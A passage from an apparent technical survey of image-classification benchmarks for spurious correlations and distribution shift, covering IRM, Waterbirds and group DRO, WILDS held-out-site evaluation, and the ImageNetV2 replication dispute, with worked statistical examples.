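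This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. In their practical version, IRMv1, $\Phi$ outputs the final score and $w$ is a multiplier fixed at 1:

$$\min_\Phi \sum_e \left( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right)$$

The gradient is zero when scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in domain $e$. Take a rule that gives a score of $+a$ or $-a$ according to a cue that agrees with the label with probability $p_e$. With the cross-entropy loss, its gradient is

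$$a\,(\sigma(a) - p_e)$$

where $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ is the confidence that corresponds to the score. The shape rule can set $\sigma(a)$ to 0.75 and pay no penalty. The colour rule that fits the pooled data sets it to 0.85, which is wrong by 0.05 in each domain, and pays 0.015 in total. Its summed loss is still lower, at 0.85 against 1.12. The shape rule therefore beats it only if $\lambda$ is above about 19.

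IRM scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in testing. A reference model, trained with ERM on greyscale digits so that it could not use colour, scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% in testing.

This success depends on how the training domains differ. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) used another coloured MNIST with two colours per label, mixed 60:40 in one training domain and 40:60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM, although a greyscale model worked perfectly. If no two labels share a colour, colour identifies the label equally well in both domains, so IRM's objective does not penalise relying on it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) also tried versions of Colored MNIST in which colour is the stable cue and the digit is not, and IRMv1 failed most clearly on those.

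In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how different the training domains have to be. Their $\gamma$ measures how far the average values of the spurious features move between domains when the stable features are held fixed. If $\gamma = 0$, even unlimited data may not reveal which features are stable. For one family of linear problems with Gaussian data, the number of examples needed grows as $1/\gamma^2$. Colored MNIST does not meet those assumptions, but the IRMv1 penalty behaves similarly there. If colour agreed with the label in 84% and 86% of images in the two training domains, instead of 80% and 90%, the penalty on the colour rule would be 25 times smaller. A few very different domains can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

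Zhou and colleagues also construct problems where the stable feature is identifiable but probably impractical to find. An exhaustive search can find it from a manageable number of examples, but takes exponential time. Any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a second problem, which they assume to be hard. That assumption is unproven and the result concerns worst cases, so it doesn't establish that finding the stable feature is computationally hard in any of the image benchmarks here.

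### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues created a correlation between bird type and background in photographs. They took bird pictures from the CUB dataset, which includes an outline of each bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then cut out each bird and pasted it onto a scene from the Places dataset, showing either water (oceans or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forests).

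In the training set, 95% of the birds of each class have the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between land and water. Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *HSFM*, list the sizes of the validation and test groups:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
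| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

The even split gives the rare groups enough test images. With the training proportions, a test set of the same size would hold about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642. At 90% accuracy, the 95% margin of error would then be 7 points instead of 2.3.

Sagawa and colleagues report average accuracy with the groups weighted by their training proportions, as they would be in a random split. The two rare groups make up only 5% of that average, so a classifier that used only the background would score 95%. This is how their ERM network could average 97.3% with a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

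### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, aims for good performance on every possible mixture of the groups. Let $L_g(\theta)$ be the average loss in group $g$ for a network with parameters $\theta$, and let $q_g$ be the group's share of the test images. The loss on that mixture is $\sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$. As with worst-group accuracy, the hardest mixture is a single group, because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. Hence

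$$\max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta) = \max_g L_g(\theta)$$

and group DRO chooses

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \max_g \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. In ERM's objective, the 56 waterbirds on land have a weight of 1.2%. Here they decide the whole objective whenever their average loss is the highest. In practice, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws an image, multiplies the weight of that image's group by $e^{\eta \ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It then updates the network in proportion to the group's weight.

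Sagawa and colleagues also used CelebA, a collection of 162,770 training portraits of celebrities, where the task is to tell blond hair from dark and the nuisance is gender. Only about 2% of the men are blond, against 24% of the women, so the only very small group is the 1,387 blond men. The table gives worst-group test accuracy on both datasets:

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
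|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong $\ell_2$ penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

With default settings, ERM and group DRO both fit almost every training image, so the training loss is near zero in every group and group DRO can't reduce it much in one group by raising it in another. An $\ell_2$ penalty on large parameters, or stopping after one pass through the data, prevents this near-perfect fit. ERM then makes many errors on the rare groups, while group DRO makes fewer errors on them but more on the other groups.

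Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group. With $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land. After a wider search over settings, accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds was 91.4% for group DRO, 88.0% for sampling all groups equally often, and 63.7% for ERM. Average accuracy was 93.5% for group DRO and 97.0% for ERM.

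ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 6.7% to 63.7% in a single paper, depending on the training settings. A claimed gain over ERM is hard to interpret without knowing how the ERM network was trained.

### What ERM has already learned

A low worst-group score could mean that the network never learned to recognise the birds, or that it learned to but gives the background too much weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested which was true by replacing the backgrounds with plain grey at test time.

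| Training data | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% agreement | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% agreement | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% agreement | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as one trained on grey backgrounds. The first network's features must therefore contain the information needed to tell the birds apart.

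Their remedy, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore trains a network by ERM, freezes every layer except the last, and fits a new last layer to a small set of images with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, this set has 133 validation images per group, or 532 in all. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. DFR thus matched group DRO, which needs a group label for every training image.

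These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so some of the bird features may come from that pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained small networks on *Dominoes*, images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder object in the bottom half. The bottom half determined the label, and the digit agreed with it in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. At 100%, worst-group accuracy was 0%. A new last layer still recovered the harder object well when it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not when it was a car or truck. At 95% and 99%, it succeeded in all three cases. ERM can therefore fail to learn the stable feature when the nuisance is both perfectly predictive and much simpler.

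Retraining the last layer has limits on ordinary photos too. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, whereas people go by shape. When the two conflicted, a standard network followed shape in 21.4% of cases, and retraining its last layer on images with scrambled textures raised this to 34.0%. A network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4%.

### Sorting photographs and changing their style

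Pasting lets the designer set every group size, but it produces unnatural pictures. The birds keep the lighting of their original photos, and the cut-outs may leave visible edges. Some backgrounds in Waterbirds also show both land and water, so the group labels are imperfect.

MetaShift needs no pasting because it sorts existing photos by what surrounds the animal. In the version that Yazdan Parast and colleagues use, the training set has 611 cats on sofas and beds and 512 dogs on benches and bikes. The test set has 201 cats and 259 dogs on shelves. It tests whether a network can classify the animals in a new context without its usual cue, whereas a dog on a sofa would give it a misleading one. Group DRO can't give more weight to dogs on sofas because the training set has none. It scored 66.0% on the worse class, compared with 64.1% for ERM.

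Style transfer changes the look of the whole picture and keeps the designer's control over group sizes. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) took twelve image collections with 20 classes each and redrew every photo in 20 styles, such as Chinese painting or clouds. Each collection therefore has 400 groups, one for each pairing of class and style. Their technique, AdaIN, adjusts a photo's neural network features to have the same mean and variance as those of a style image, then turns them back into a picture. All 20 versions of a photo go into the same split, since otherwise the test set would contain near-duplicates of training images.

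Restyling can also make the object harder to recognise. To check their chosen styles, Mussard and colleagues divided a classifier's accuracy on the restyled photos by its accuracy on the originals. The ratio was above 0.8 for every style but could be below 1, so part of a low score may come from the restyling itself.

In their experiments, each of $K$ classes has one dominant style, and every other combination keeps only a fraction $\mu$ of its training images. They found that ERM caught up with the methods that don't use group labels as $K$ grew to 12, and suggest that diversity itself reduces the bias. However, the planted correlation also weakens as $K$ grows. The share of a class's training images in its dominant style is

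$$\frac{1}{1 + (K-1)\mu}$$

With $\mu = 0.1$, this is 91% for two classes but only 48% for twelve. Keeping it at 91% with twelve classes would require a $\mu$ of about 0.009. Until someone repeats the experiment with that value, a weaker correlation is an equally good explanation.

### Many groups, few images

Twelve classes and twelve styles give 144 groups, and worst-group accuracy becomes unstable with that many. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 80% in every group and each group has 20 test images. The lowest measured accuracy is typically about 70% with four groups and about 55% with 144. Mussard and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall almost to zero on some of their collections while overall accuracy stayed fairly high.

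Worst-group accuracy is also too noisy to be a good guide for choosing training settings. One suggested alternative is the average accuracy of the three worst groups. On a texture collection, choosing by this average gave better final worst-group accuracy than choosing by the worst group alone whenever there were at least four classes and four styles. With eight of each, even choosing by plain accuracy did slightly better than choosing by the worst group.

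Correlating the class with several nuisances at once makes the rare groups even smaller. The Waterbirds training set has 1,113 waterbirds, and the background matches the class for about 95% of them. If a second nuisance, such as the colour of the light, also matched the class 95% of the time, independently of the background, only about three waterbirds would have neither the usual background nor the usual light. Stylized Meta-Album does not test this case because it has only one nuisance, with many values.

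A related difficulty is that the nuisance feature may be unknown. Sagawa and colleagues simulated this on CelebA by replacing gender with "wearing lipstick" and adding four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's accuracy on the worst of the original four groups fell from 86.7% to 78.9%, still far above ERM's 37.8%. Wearing lipstick is closely related to gender, so the result is little evidence of how group DRO would handle a nuisance that nobody has thought of.

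### Where the scores stand

Most recent methods are designed to work without group labels for the training images. The table shows worst-group accuracies that Yazdan Parast and colleagues collected in March 2026, mostly from earlier papers. DaC cuts up and recombines training images, and DDB generates new ones with a diffusion model. HSFM, Yazdan Parast and colleagues' own method, freezes an ERM network and adjusts the features of a few training images until a last layer trained on the adjusted features does better on the hardest validation images.

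| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 74.6% | 30.6% | 64.1% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation images | 91.4% | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| DFR | Validation images, to fit the last layer | 92.3% | 88.3% | 72.8% |
| DaC | Validation images, to choose settings | 92.3% | 81.9% | 78.3% |
| DDB | Validation images, to choose settings | 93.0% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
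| HSFM | Validation images, to choose settings | 93.1% | 89.2% | 77.2% |

Waterbirds no longer separates the leading methods. The last four are within 0.8 percentage points of each other, a difference of about five birds in a rare test group of 642. They also match or slightly exceed the 91.9% that Kirichenko and colleagues got by training on balanced data, so little of the planted correlation's effect remains.

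The published error ranges for Waterbirds scores can mislead because they are calculated differently. HSFM's ±0.1 is the spread over three training runs, whereas Sagawa and colleagues calculated Group DRO's ±1.1 from the number of test images. By their formula, HSFM's range would be ±1.0.

On CelebA, the smallest test group has 180 portraits of blond men, so a score near 89% has a 95% margin of error of 4.6 points. The methods being compared may also have been trained on different data. Yazdan Parast and colleagues describe a reduced training set of 48,534 portraits with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, but their figures for group DRO and DFR are identical to those in the original papers, and the original group DRO model was trained on all 162,770 portraits.

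MetaShift still shows large differences, but its 81 validation images, like its test images, have cats and dogs on shelves. DFR fits its last layer to these images, and HSFM uses them to guide its training. Both therefore learn from labelled examples of the test context, which ERM and group DRO never train on. Waterbirds gives a similar advantage, because its validation set has far more birds on the wrong background than a random part of the training set would. A method that needs no group labels in training may still depend on a validation set with enough of the rare cases.

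## Testing on cameras, hospitals and regions left out of training

Researchers planted the correlations in Waterbirds and Colored MNIST, but many real collections already contain shifts, and image records make them easy to find. A wildlife photo comes with a camera ID, a tissue slide with the hospital's name, and a satellite image with a date and coordinates. A benchmark builder can use these records to sort the images into domains, which are sets that share a source, and then train on some domains and test on others. Domain generalisation is the task of doing well on domains absent from training.

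Benchmark builders who hold out whole cameras, hospitals or regions gain realism but give up control over what changes between training and test. A new camera changes the background, angle, light and mix of animals all at once, so the test measures only their combined effect.

### Twenty cameras in the American Southwest

Biologists leave camera traps in the wild, where heat or motion triggers the shutter. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses 57,868 photos from 20 of these cameras to measure how well a classifier works at a new location. All the cameras were in one region, so the species stayed the same while the surroundings changed.

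"Recognition in Terra Incognita" picked nine of its 20 cameras at random for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, photos from odd-numbered days became an in-distribution test set, and photos from even-numbered days went into training, apart from 5% kept for validation. The paper alternated days because splitting at a single date added a second shift, as the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons.

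Beery and colleagues trained a classifier that got 20.83% of photos wrong at the cameras used in training and 41.08% wrong at new ones. They then removed the empty photos and tried cropping the rest to the animal.

| Input | Error at training cameras | Error at new cameras | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photo | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 points | 2.2 |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 points | 2.4 |

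Cropping halves the percentage-point gap between the error at cameras used in training and the error at cameras left out, but slightly raises the ratio of the two errors. Whether it helps generalisation therefore depends on the measure. Cropping also makes the animals larger in the frame at every camera, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the background.

The overall mix of species was similar at the training cameras and the new ones, and Beery and colleagues conclude that the mix probably does not explain the drop. But each camera has its own mix. If one camera photographs mostly bobcats, a classifier can learn to use its background as a clue that the animal is a bobcat. It cannot learn such a clue for a camera it has never seen, so some of the drop comes from losing information that was useful at the training cameras.

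Researchers still use these photos. *WildIng* (2026) pairs them with photos from the African savanna to study geographical shift, a larger change than Beery and colleagues intended.

### How WILDS divides three collections

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) contains ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that arise in real use. Three of the image tasks hold out domains in different ways.

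iWildCam has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several countries. The classifier chooses among 182 labels, one of which is "empty". Koh and colleagues first divided the cameras at random into validation, test and remaining cameras. They then divided the remaining cameras' photos by date, again at random, to get a training set and two in-distribution sets.

| Part | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
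| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| In-distribution validation | Training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| In-distribution test | Training cameras, other days | 8,154 |
| Held-out validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| Held-out test | 48 others | 42,791 |

All photos from one burst stay in the same part. Some cameras had photos from too few dates to be split between training and the two in-distribution sets, so Koh and colleagues put all photos from those cameras into training. The in-distribution test therefore leaves out some of the cameras with the least data, which may make it a little easier.

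Camelyon17 consists of small patches from 50 slides of lymph node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, a fourth supplies the held-out validation set, and a fifth supplies the 85,054 test patches. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth because its patches looked the most distinctive. An in-distribution validation set comes from the same 30 slides as the training patches.

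FMoW contains satellite images, which the classifier sorts into 62 types of building or land use. Training images date from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2016, and test images from 2016 onwards. Further images from before 2013 serve as an in-distribution test. Every split includes all five world regions, so only the years are new. The score is the classifier's accuracy in the region where it performs worst.

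### Separating difficulty from shift

Suppose a tumour classifier scores lower at a new hospital. The shift may have hurt it, or the new hospital's slides may be harder for any classifier, including one trained there. Write $s(A \to B)$ for the score of a model trained on images from $A$ and tested on images from $B$, with $P$ for the training sites and $Q$ for the held-out ones. The drop then has two parts:

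$$s(P \to P) - s(P \to Q) = \underbrace{s(P \to P) - s(Q \to Q)}_{\text{difference in difficulty}} + \underbrace{s(Q \to Q) - s(P \to Q)}_{\text{effect of the shift}}$$

Separating them requires $s(Q \to Q)$, the score of a reference model (an oracle) trained on images from the test distribution. Koh and colleagues describe five comparators that vary in how closely they approximate this score.

| Comparator | Trained on | Tested on | What its lead over the held-out score contains |
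|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Held-out sites | Held-out sites | The effect of the shift, if the training sets are equally large |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and held-out sites | Held-out sites | The effect of the shift, probably underestimated |
| Train-to-train | Training sites | Training sites | The shift and the full difference in difficulty |
| Random split | All sites, shuffled | All sites, shuffled | The shift and part of the difference in difficulty |
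| Average | The usual training set | All groups together | The worst group's shortfall, whatever its cause |

Koh and colleagues did not use the test-to-test comparator, or oracle, for any dataset, because a fair version needs about as many training images from the held-out sites as the ordinary training set contains. They usually used mixed-to-test instead, which adds images from the held-out sites to the training set or substitutes them for part of it. For iWildCam they used train-to-train, reasoning that drawing many cameras at random should make the two sets about equally difficult.

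The choice of comparison can overturn a conclusion about what causes a performance gap. Koh and colleagues also considered a non-image dataset of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon. Models performed much worse on some racial groups and locations than on others. Training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not reduce the disparities, so a shift was not the cause, and the researchers left the dataset out of the benchmark.

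An oracle trained on images from the held-out cameras would learn which animals visit each camera, information that a classifier trained without local data lacks. A better training method therefore may not be able to close the gap between the two.

### What ERM scored

The table gives the scores of networks trained by ERM. The last column is the mixed-to-test comparator.

| Dataset and score | Training sites or years | Held-out sites or years | Held-out, after training on some of their data |
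|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | Not run |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 82.9% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 58.3% | 32.3% | 48.6% |

**iWildCam.** Koh and colleagues use macro F1 because protected and endangered species are rare in the photos but often the most important to monitor. About a third of the photos are empty, and plain accuracy rewards a classifier heavily for recognising those. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

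| Test set | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training cameras, validation days | 82.5% | 48.8 |
| Training cameras, test days | 75.7% | 47.0 |
| 32 validation cameras | 62.7% | 37.4 |
| 48 test cameras | 71.6% | 31.0 |

Accuracy falls by 4.1 points between the two main test sets. This is less than the 6.8-point difference between two sets of days at the same cameras, so the fall in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a shift. In macro F1, both scores at training cameras are at least 9.6 points above both scores at held-out cameras, which is fairly strong evidence of a drop, though its size is uncertain. Of the two held-out sets, the validation cameras have lower accuracy but higher macro F1, partly because they have fewer empty photos and partly because the two sets contain different species.

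Macro F1 can also depend heavily on a few photos of a rare species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) tested classifiers on 20,212 British camera-trap images, including three of muntjac deer and three of red squirrels. Each set of three came from a single burst, so the F1 score for either species could depend on one passing animal.

The 93.2% validation accuracy on Camelyon17 probably overestimates accuracy on new slides from the training hospitals, because the validation patches come from the training slides and neighbouring patches can share two-thirds of their pixels. Part of the 23-point drop may therefore come from testing on new slides rather than new hospitals.

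To test whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set. This added about 5,000 patches and raised accuracy on the other nine slides from 71.0% to 82.9%. At least half of the drop therefore seems to come from having no slides from that hospital in training. The cause of the remaining 10 points is unclear, since a single slide may not be enough to learn from.

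Scores on the test hospital also vary widely between training runs that differ only in random seed, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over ten runs. With that spread, the average scores of two equally good methods, each run three times, would differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Koh and colleagues ask for ten runs on this dataset and three on most others.

The size of the drop also depends on how the researcher picks the final network. Koh and colleagues chose training settings and stopping points by accuracy at the fourth hospital. When they chose by accuracy at the training hospitals instead, in-distribution accuracy rose to 98.7%, but accuracy at the fifth hospital, which was used for testing, fell to 65.8%. The gap widened from 23 points to 33.

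On FMoW, average accuracy fell from 59.7% on the older images to 53.0% on the newer ones. Koh and colleagues also report accuracy for the worst region, because some regions have far fewer images than others and the average could hide a failure there. Accuracy in Africa fell from 69.1% to 32.3%, while the other four regions lost between 3 and 11 points. Africa had been one of the two best regions on the older images, so comparing regions on those images alone would not have revealed the problem.

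A network trained on the same number of images, half of them recent, reached 48.6% in its worst region. By the formula above, 16 points of the 26-point drop are due to the shift and 10 to difficulty, although comparing with this network may understate the effect of the shift.

Africa has few images, but so does Oceania, which kept the highest accuracy, so scarcity alone is not a sufficient explanation. Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift is partly responsible, since African images show more single homes and fewer recreational facilities than those from other regions. They found no label shift of similar size between earlier and later years in the dataset as a whole, so label shift does not readily explain why Africa did well before 2013.

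### Results from 2026

In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks on all three datasets. They mainly studied whether a network's confidence matches its accuracy, but they also report average accuracy on the held-out test sets. For training with no special method, the table compares their results with those of Koh and colleagues.

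| Average held-out accuracy | Koh and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 71.6% | 77.5% |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 86.8% |
| FMoW | 53.0% | 52.3% |

Zhang and colleagues gained 16.5 points on Camelyon17 with the same type of network that Koh and colleagues used. The most obvious difference is that Zhang and colleagues started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, whereas Koh and colleagues started from random weights. WILDS has separate leaderboards for the two approaches, and anyone comparing results across them would attribute the effect of pretraining to the training method.

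Their own method, using a newer type of network called the Swin Transformer, reached 91.5% at the test hospital and 90.7% on a validation set that they label in-distribution. These scores suggest that the gap has closed, but only if the validation set came from the training hospitals. WILDS also has a Camelyon17 validation set from the fourth hospital, and if they used that one, both scores are from hospitals left out of training and don't measure the drop.

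Held-out accuracy on Camelyon17 has risen a great deal, while average accuracy on FMoW has hardly changed under ordinary training. These results include neither macro F1 nor worst-region accuracy, so they cannot show how far the official gaps on iWildCam and FMoW have narrowed.

Results on altered splits are also inconclusive. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on FMoW and on a version of iWildCam with the photos grouped by location. The method trains one classifier per source domain, then uses unlabelled images from the new domain to choose which classifiers to rely on. For a forest camera, it would rely mainly on classifiers from similar forests. A park would have such unlabelled images, so using them is sensible, but they give the method information about the new site that ERM in WILDS does not use.

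### Random sites and difficult sites

iWildCam's test cameras are a random draw, so their average score estimates performance at a new camera from the same pool. The cameras in that pool are not a random sample of the world's, and a park with unfamiliar species could do much worse.

Camelyon17's test hospital is a deliberate stress test. ERM scored 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, which is the test hospital. If Koh and colleagues had swapped the roles of these two hospitals, the reported drop might have been about 8 points instead of 23 (the 84.9% is slightly inflated, because they used the fourth hospital to choose the network). A difficult site is good for finding failures, but its score is a poor guide to accuracy at a typical new hospital.

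The 85,054 test patches can give a false sense of precision, since they all come from ten slides at one hospital. For a claim about new hospitals, the sample size is the number of hospitals. Suppose a classifier passes if it exceeds some required accuracy, and it passes at all of $k$ randomly chosen sites. With 95% confidence, the share of sites where it would fail is at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

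If a classifier passes at every hospital tested, and those hospitals were sampled at random, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of hospitals where it would fail is 95% after one hospital, 78% after two and 6% after 48. Passing at two hospitals is therefore compatible with failing at most others. A failure is more informative, because one is enough to refute the claim that the classifier works everywhere.

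With many sites, a researcher can measure the uncertainty in a score by resampling whole sites instead of single images. The researcher draws sites at random with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this many times to see how much it varies. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) used this method for a camera-trap classifier and found an accuracy of 90.1% on outside datasets, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.8%. With only one test hospital, every draw would return the same hospital, so the interval would have zero width.

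When a dataset has only a few sites, holding out each in turn at least shows how much the score depends on which site is left out. Koh and colleagues did this with groups of countries in PovertyMap, a smaller WILDS dataset that uses satellite images to estimate wealth. Doing the same with Camelyon17 would give scores for five hospitals instead of one.

The choice of datasets needs the same caution as the choice of sites. Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if ERM's score dropped substantially. They left out datasets where it did not, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. Because of this selection, the drops in WILDS cannot be used to estimate how often a new site causes harm, although they do show that real shifts can be harmful.

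## Collecting new test images for models already trained on ImageNet

A WILDS experiment starts with training a new network. Testing existing networks on new images takes less computation. ImageNet suits this approach well because researchers have published hundreds of networks trained on the same set of about 1.3 million web photos to recognise the same 1,000 classes. They usually report accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, so anyone can run the networks on new images of the same classes and compare the accuracies.

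These new test sets rarely come with training images, so readers usually can't train an oracle to find out whether a low score comes from a harmful shift or from harder pictures. They have to infer it from how the collectors chose the images.

### ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new ImageNet test set to check for adaptive overfitting after years of tuning on the same validation images. They searched Flickr for photos from about the same years as ImageNet's. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original validation photos, so Recht and colleagues could estimate how selection frequencies were distributed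 in ImageNet and draw ten new images per class to match that distribution.

Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Five of the networks show the pattern:

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-5 Large | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
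| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images, and their accuracies on the two test sets follow a nearly straight line. Recent networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning to the original test set had inflated their scores more. Recht and colleagues concede that tuning could still have inflated every score by the same amount.

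They also drew two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates. All three sets have correct labels, and each has an average selection frequency of at least 0.71, the value measured for the original images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
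| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

A detail of the cleaning step thus changes the result by 14 points, which is about the accuracy gap between the best and worst of the tested convolutional networks that outperform AlexNet. "Accuracy on new ImageNet photos" has no single value unless we specify how clear the photos must be.

### How noisy annotation made the new images harder

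ImageNetV2 was meant to match the original in clarity. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it did not, because about ten workers per image give only a rough estimate of the image's selection frequency.

Suppose images are either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select them, or unclear, meaning 60% would. In ImageNet, which has already been cleaned once, 80% of the images are clear. In the raw Flickr pool, 20% are. The probability that exactly 8 of 10 workers select an image is 0.19 if it is clear and 0.12 if it is unclear. By Bayes' rule, an image with this result is clear with probability 87% if it comes from ImageNet and 29% if it comes from Flickr. The average true selection frequency of such images is therefore 86% in ImageNet and 69% in the Flickr pool, although the measured value is 80% for both. Matching on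 the measured value therefore gives the new test set a larger share of unclear images than ImageNet has.

Engstrom and colleagues derive a formula for a smoother version of this example. If true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution in ImageNet, matching with $n$ workers per image produces the mixture

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{Flickr}}$$

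With $\alpha=\beta=2$, the target mean is 0.600. Ten workers give 0.571 and forty give 0.591, so more workers shrink the bias without removing it.

"Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication" measured the actual bias between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 by showing each image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency, the share of workers who judged that an image matched its label, was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas the first round of annotation had put ImageNetV2 two points ahead. The paper then reweighted the ImageNetV2 images to match ImageNet's selection frequencies and recalculated the drop in accuracy.

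| Correction | Remaining drop |
|---|---|
| None | 11.7 points |
| Reweighting by the new measurements | 5.7 points |
| Also removing an estimate of the leftover noise bias (jackknife) | 4.6 points |
| Fitting a model of the true frequencies instead | 3.6 ± 1.5 points |

The last figure depends on the shape of the fitted curves, but the 5.7 figure relies on few assumptions beyond the new annotations, and that correction alone removes half of the drop. The original annotations support the same conclusion, since the drop grew from 12 to 14 points when Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten.

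Recht and colleagues had suggested that the new images were slightly harder, so the dispute is over how to interpret the 11.7-point drop. Most of the drop reflects photos that people also find less clear, so it is weak evidence that networks fail on new photos as clear as the old ones. After the correction, the advantage of the more accurate networks is also no longer distinguishable from zero.

Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, and accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. In *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022) scored each image by how uncertain the averaged predictions of ten networks were. The mean score was 0.357 on the original test images and 0.550 on the new ones. This is consistent with the new images being harder, though networks trained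 on CIFAR-10 would also be uncertain about clear photos of an unfamiliar kind.

### ObjectNet controls how people take the photos

New test images that match the old photos share their biases, such as chairs that stand upright and face the camera. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) uses photos commissioned to reduce these biases. Workers photographed household objects in their own homes, and a phone app randomly assigned each photo one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations. An outline on the phone's screen showed how to align the object. Of 95,824 photos, 50,000 passed checking. They cover 313 classes, of which 113 are also in ImageNet.

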